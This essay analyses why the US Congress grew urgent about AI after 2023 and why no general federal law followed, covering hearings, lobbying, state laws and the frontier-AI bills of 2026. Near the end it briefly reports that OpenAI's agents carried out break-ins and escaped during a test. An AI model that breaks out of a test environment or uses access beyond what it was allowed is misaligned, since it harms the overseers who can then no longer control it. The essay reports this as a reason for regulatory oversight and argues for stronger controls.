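Some ideas came fairly close to nationalisation. Like Ian Hogarth, Marcus took CERN as a model, in his case for an international body to work on AI safety. Bengio told the July hearing that non-profit laboratories overseen by several governments should develop defences against rogue AI. He did not want any one country to control superhuman AI alone, in case that country stopped being a democracy. This is also a good argument against a purely national takeover. Hawley, much like later supporters of public ownership,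 feared a world in which two or three AI companies were "governments unto themselves". But he wanted to give people the right to sue those companies, and never suggested that the state should buy them.

| Claim | Who raised it in Congress | In what words | What measure it produced | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should pause | Hawley asked about it; Blumenthal and Booker dismissed it; Schumer recalled the letter | Blumenthal: "The world won't wait" | None; licensing was the nearest alternative | – |
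| AI will take jobs | Blumenthal, Hawley and Schumer, among others | Blumenthal: "the loss of huge numbers of jobs" | A workforce forum, a bill for a federal report, and a monitoring duty in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The bill lapsed; the framework did not become law |
| AI might end humanity | Blumenthal, Kennedy and Schumer | Kennedy: someone could use AI "to kill all of us" | A doomsday forum, and licensing in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The forum led to a roadmap without legal force; the framework did not become law |
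| The state should own AI | Nobody at the two Judiciary hearings | – | None in 2023 | Sanders introduced a bill for half-ownership in 2026 |

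## How far the warnings explain Congress's urgency, and why no federal law followed

Members of Congress had discussed AI for years before ChatGPT, but in 2023 they gave it far more time. Possible reasons are the warnings about jobs and extinction, the chatbots themselves, regret over social media, rivalry with China, lobbying by companies, and advisers paid by private donors. Comparing these explanations requires a measure of urgency. The four available measures are how many people committees question about AI, how many bills members introduce, how much time leaders give the subject, and what members say about it.

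### Many more hearings and bills, but few laws

Hearings changed the most. The witness figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a university research institute. The figures for bills and committee reports come from the previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Measure | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017; 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 |
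| AI bills proposed in Congress | In 2022, a little over a third of the 2024 number | 171 in 2023; 221 in 2024 |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | 74 in 2021–22 | 136 in 2023–24 |

The number of witnesses rose from 5 to 18 over five years, then rose sevenfold in one year. Mentions of AI in congressional documents had started growing earlier, before ChatGPT or the open letter calling for a pause. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–20 Congress focused on AI or mentioned it. References to AI in legislation, committee reports and research briefings had more than tripled since the previous Congress.

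Combining different researchers' counts of AI bills is risky. The count of 173 probably includes many bills that mention AI only in passing, so putting Harris's count of at least 75 for 2021–22 after it would make it look as if Congress had lost interest.

Congress passed four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024, or less than 2%. That slightly understates its output, because members also attach AI provisions to large bills on other subjects, especially the annual defence bill.

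Congressional leaders gave AI an unusual amount of time. Schumer's nine forums had 165 guests, according to Fortune. But more than 65 senators came to the first forum and only a handful to the last two, so urgency, as measured by attendance, was fading before the year ended.

### What each explanation predicts

If one of the six explanations is right, attention should have risen at a particular time, and members should have talked about particular things.

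| Explanation | When attention should rise | What members should talk about |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings | After the pause letter of March 2023, and again after the extinction statement in May | Pauses, extinction and job losses |
| The chatbots | Between November 2022 and March 2023 | False answers, fakes and strange behaviour |
| Regret over social media | Whenever a new consumer technology spreads quickly | Children, privacy and the cost of waiting |
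| Rivalry with China | Steadily, from well before 2023 | Competitiveness, chips and military uses |
| Company lobbying | When companies expect regulation | Rules that companies can live with, or that hurt their competitors |
| Privately funded advisers | When the advisers arrive, and first in the offices that employ them | Extinction, biological weapons and licensing |

### The chatbots came first

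Two committees held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter. By then a chatbot had alarmed people in Congress. In February the *New York Times* had put a columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on its front page. In recollections published by IDDP (2024), a research institute at George Washington University, a former congressional technology adviser said that technology journalism had caught lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". Ambrose (2023) also attributed that spring's "frenzy of activity" in Congress to the launch of chatbots and language models.

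Schumer also began working on AI before the most famous warnings. He outlined a framework in April, according to *POLL*, a press release from Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for rules on large technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023) reported that three senators had agreed to help him steer Congress's response before Altman testified on 16 May. The pause letter may have hastened these steps, but the extinction statement came after them.

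In the past, warnings alone had little effect on Congress. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for some twenty years, and Altman had written about human extinction in 2015. Likewise, the *Statement on Superintelligence* attracted tens of thousands of signatures in late 2025, while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better than any before it at attacking computer systems.

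Politicians seem to take warnings seriously mainly when a product makes them believable. The chatbots best explain why Congress became interested when it did, and the letters help explain what it then discussed. Without the letters, committees would probably still have held hearings on AI, but Schumer might not have asked 17 people for the probability of doom. Nobody can measure the two effects separately, because people wrote the letters in response to the chatbots.

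### Regret over social media and rivalry with China

Members of Congress often said they did not want to repeat their failure to regulate social media. The Brennan Center quotes Blumenthal admitting that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". Congress had held prominent hearings in 2018 on election interference and data harvesting, but had passed neither a privacy law nor new rules for platforms. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*, advocacy groups said lawmakers were trying to avoid such failures and praised how quickly they were studying AI.

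This regret helps explain why members reacted within weeks to a product that had so far hurt few people. It cannot explain why the urgency came when it did, since Congress had as much to regret in 2022. Nor did it lead members to legislate. Congress held hearings on AI but passed no general law, as it had done after the 2018 hearings.

Rivalry with China was also an old concern. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) analysed 28 of the year's hearings and found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. It also found that members moved during the year from talk of a new agency towards rules for specific harms, which would be surprising if the extinction warnings were driving members. However, Chamber of Progress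 has technology companies as partners, and such companies have reason to welcome that shift.

The choice of witnesses also suggests that security mattered more than jobs. In Stanford HAI's data for 2017 to 2025, House committees heard 49 witnesses on AI in national security and defence, and 15 on education and the workforce. Fear of China seems to have had the most influence on which measures members would consider. It gave them a reason to reject a pause and spend more on AI, but did little to make them regulate companies.

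### Lobbyists and privately funded advisers

Some critics think the companies themselves steered politicians towards worrying about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talked about future catastrophes so that politicians would worry less about discrimination and deepfakes, and would think only the companies could control the technology. Kayser-Bril points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later pushed to weaken the European Union's AI law.

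That sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings caused von der Leyen to change her position. The companies also did not escape regulation in Europe. According to Stanford HAI, since August 2025 the AI law has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to assess those risks. Companies trying to avoid such rules would have had little reason to exaggerate the danger of large models.

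Witness lists from congressional hearings offer a weak test of whether companies' lobbying created Congress's urgency about AI, since they miss private meetings, where much lobbying happens. Industry supplied 28% of witnesses at AI hearings in the 2021–22 Congress and 27% in the 2023–24 Congress. Its share rose to 37% only in 2025, after federal policy had turned against regulation. If companies had created the urgency of 2023, one might expect their share to have risen then. This suggests that companies had more influence over how Congress acted on its interest in AI than over whether it was interested.

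The argument about privately funded advisers began in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Fortune, 2023). Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms.

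Politico later reported in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that all three Senate offices helping Schumer with AI had AI or biosecurity advisers funded by Open Philanthropy. One researcher, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, thought the advisers relied on repetition, with "that messaging constantly in your face". Robin Hanson, an economist who used to belong to the same movement, said people in technology who disagreed had no comparable funding.

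Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that worrying about catastrophes did not mean dismissing other research. He said people had called the organisation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived, and that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks from AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who sympathised with the funded advisers, said they were sincere. He added that the funders had begun building their network nearly ten years earlier, when hardly anyone in Washington was interested.

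Hammond's point about the ten years is evidence that the advisers did not cause the urgency, because they were in Washington long before it began. Their influence is also hard to find in the legislation. The bill that Schumer and his three colleagues introduced in October 2023 contained nothing on preventing extinction.

Members judged for themselves what such groups told them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he believed they were sincere but wondered why so few asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential risks but stressed the AI that people were already using. The advisers could still have affected which experts were invited and which questions senators asked, and that influence would not be visible in bills. Private donors should not choose congressional staff, even when the staff are right.

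### Did a belief in inevitability rule out a pause?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the assumptions behind the senators' questions. The study covered all six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Using thematic analysis, Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on what the speakers assumed about AI. Leach separately sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented.

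Three beliefs came up often among company witnesses and senators:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Russell, though no company executive, estimated the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach found that senators dropped the witnesses' qualifications, so that possible cures for cancer became things AI would do.
- Nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Booker used the same image.
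- American AI serves American values. Witnesses and senators contrasted it with a Chinese system, and treated light regulation as the American way.

Leach argues that the belief that nobody could stop AI ruled out a pause, since there would be no point in designing a law to do so. Blumenthal had said he did not think a pause would happen, even though he knew that experts had asked for one and feared that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

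The study usefully points out that the senators went from predicting that companies would not stop to assuming that Congress could not make them, a step they rarely defended. But Leach goes too far in saying that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that might slow AI. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can delay a model indefinitely.

Believing that AI is inevitable also differs from fearing China, though both are reasons to oppose a pause. Someone who only fears that China would continue alone has a strong reason to negotiate with it, while someone who thinks AI is unstoppable has none. Blumenthal could have meant either when he said "the world won't wait", and a method that groups similar statements cannot easily separate the two.

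Leach also suggests that senators picked up these beliefs from the industry, but the genie example does not support this. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third, and both were repeating a cliché.

Another reason for caution is that Leach alone coded the testimony, so there is no second opinion on which passages fit which theme. The paper also does not report how often each belief appeared. Leach starts from the critical position that AI models copy and predict but never learn, and treats most promises about AI as hype. That position led Leach to notice assumptions that other people miss, but may also have made them seem more dominant than they were.

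Leach counts 21 witnesses in the method section and appendix, but writes in the findings that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen". Ten of 21 would be slightly under half. In the appendix, Leach labels only eight witnesses solely as technology industry. The ten probably also include Marcus and Bengio, who are listed under both academia and industry. Neither man was there to defend a company's interests, so Leach is wrong to describe the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the industry.

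### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI policy laboratory at Purdue University, tested whether warnings work better on politicians as stories or as facts. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar about AI.

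Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended the seminar.

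Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group (for example, 13 responses per 1,000 legislators instead of 10). Expert information worked about as well. Messages about social and ethical problems did as well as those about economics and geopolitics with legislators from both parties. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had no AI laws or their legislature had more staff and resources.

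The experiment makes it plausible that vivid warnings helped get Congress's attention in 2023, since busy politicians did not need technical detail to become interested. It does not show that stories about catastrophe work better than other stories, because none of its examples involved a catastrophe. Clicking on a link is also a very small commitment, and a legislator who finds a story fascinating can still vote against every bill on the subject.

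### What voters wanted

Members of Congress who wanted to regulate AI had some public support in 2023. On the day Altman testified, the Tech Oversight Project publicised a national survey by the polling firm Change Research. In it, 41% of voters wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI policy, and 20% preferred technology companies. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Only 15% thought regulation would stifle innovation.

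In the same survey, 54% of voters wanted Congress to act swiftly on rules that the question described as protecting privacy, fairness and safety while bringing the most benefit for the least risk. Hardly anyone would oppose such rules, so 54% is a fairly weak result. About a third of voters were undecided. None of the published questions mentioned extinction, a pause or job losses.

The votes to restrict data centres in November 2026 are better evidence of strong feeling than a survey, because the measures have consequences. But they address a narrower question, since somebody who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and may have no view on how Congress should regulate models.

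### Biden's order and its revocation

While Congress held forums, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, helped draft the order in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. This is a clearer case of possible private donor influence than anything in the 2023 bills.

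Congress did not turn the order into a statute. In its May 2024 roadmap, the Senate working group left legislation to individual committees. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development. Mondaq notes that a bipartisan House task force also published recommendations that year. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so any law would have needed support from both parties, but their concerns differed.

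President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting duties after less than 15 months. In his own order that month, he made American dominance in AI the goal and told agencies to remove barriers to it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, contrasts this period with 2023, when OpenAI openly argued for licensing. Two years later the federal government was trying to prevent even states from regulating frontier AI.

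### The fight over state laws

The AI moratorium that came closest to passing Congress was a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House approved it in 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump tried again by executive order in December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. It also made some federal funding depend on states' cooperation. It exempted rules on child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchases of AI.

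States continued to pass AI laws. Stanford HAI, which counts only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence", recorded 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted more than 100 further laws by 1 July 2026. A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers of large models to publish safety protocols and report dangerous incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

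But states had trouble with broad laws too. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests before release. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing, then postponed it to mid-2026. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its bill before passing it. So Congress's procedures cannot be the whole reason it failed to pass a law. Many people who favour regulating AI object once a bill specifies who must do what, and narrow bills have fewer opponents.

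Congress has also passed narrow laws. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. In December 2025 Congress passed a defence bill with rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of explicit fakes sue the people who make them. But according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), Klobuchar's proposed ban on deceptive AI depictions of candidates had got no further than its introduction in the current Congress.

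### The 2026 attempts at a general law

Mythos revived interest in a general law on frontier AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have provided for voluntary government testing of models and required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

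The layoff rule is one of several proposals to collect information on job losses. In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced a separate bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Compulsory reports would be better evidence than the explanations employers now volunteer. But a rule limited to mass layoffs would miss the young people whom companies never hire, and neither proposal would give displaced workers any help.

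The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the bipartisan draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, and reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock thought it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but believed it would do more harm than good because it blocked state laws.

The dispute over state laws makes a bargain very difficult. AI companies would accept federal rules mainly to avoid following dozens of different state laws, so a federal law that left the state laws in place would only add to their obligations. For people who want strict rules, a weak federal law that cancels California's would be worse than no federal law. Both groups can therefore prefer the present situation to the other's idea of a compromise, even if both want Congress to act.

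Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced. Its requirements, including outside audits and incident reports, depended on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road". The bill still aimed for uniform national standards instead of differing state ones.

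Even the disclosure of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that month did not bring a vote. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then the leaders who decide which bills get a vote were a bigger obstacle than a lack of proposals. Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on bills that their own president might veto.

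### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They call it "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none would override stronger state laws.

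| Proposal | Sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others |

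Schiff's bill revives Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and would give a legal basis to the informal approvals that the Trump administration already expects. But the licence would apply to release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a developer could follow the bill's approval rule and still have the same accident.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem better, since evaluators inside a company might notice what its staff had missed. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the three proposals, it comes closest to the 2023 pause letter, but limiting the rate of growth would avoid the sudden jump that could follow a pause. However, the regulator would first need a reliable way to measure capabilities, and most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

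Leaving state laws in place removes the objection Bullock and others raised, but it also removes the companies' main reason to support a federal law. The sponsors will have to start again in January, when the new Congress begins. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Even with control of both chambers, Democrats will need Republican support in the Senate to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

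The executive branch is setting its own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies may well comply, since the government is also their customer. But unless Congress writes the requirement into law, a later president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules.
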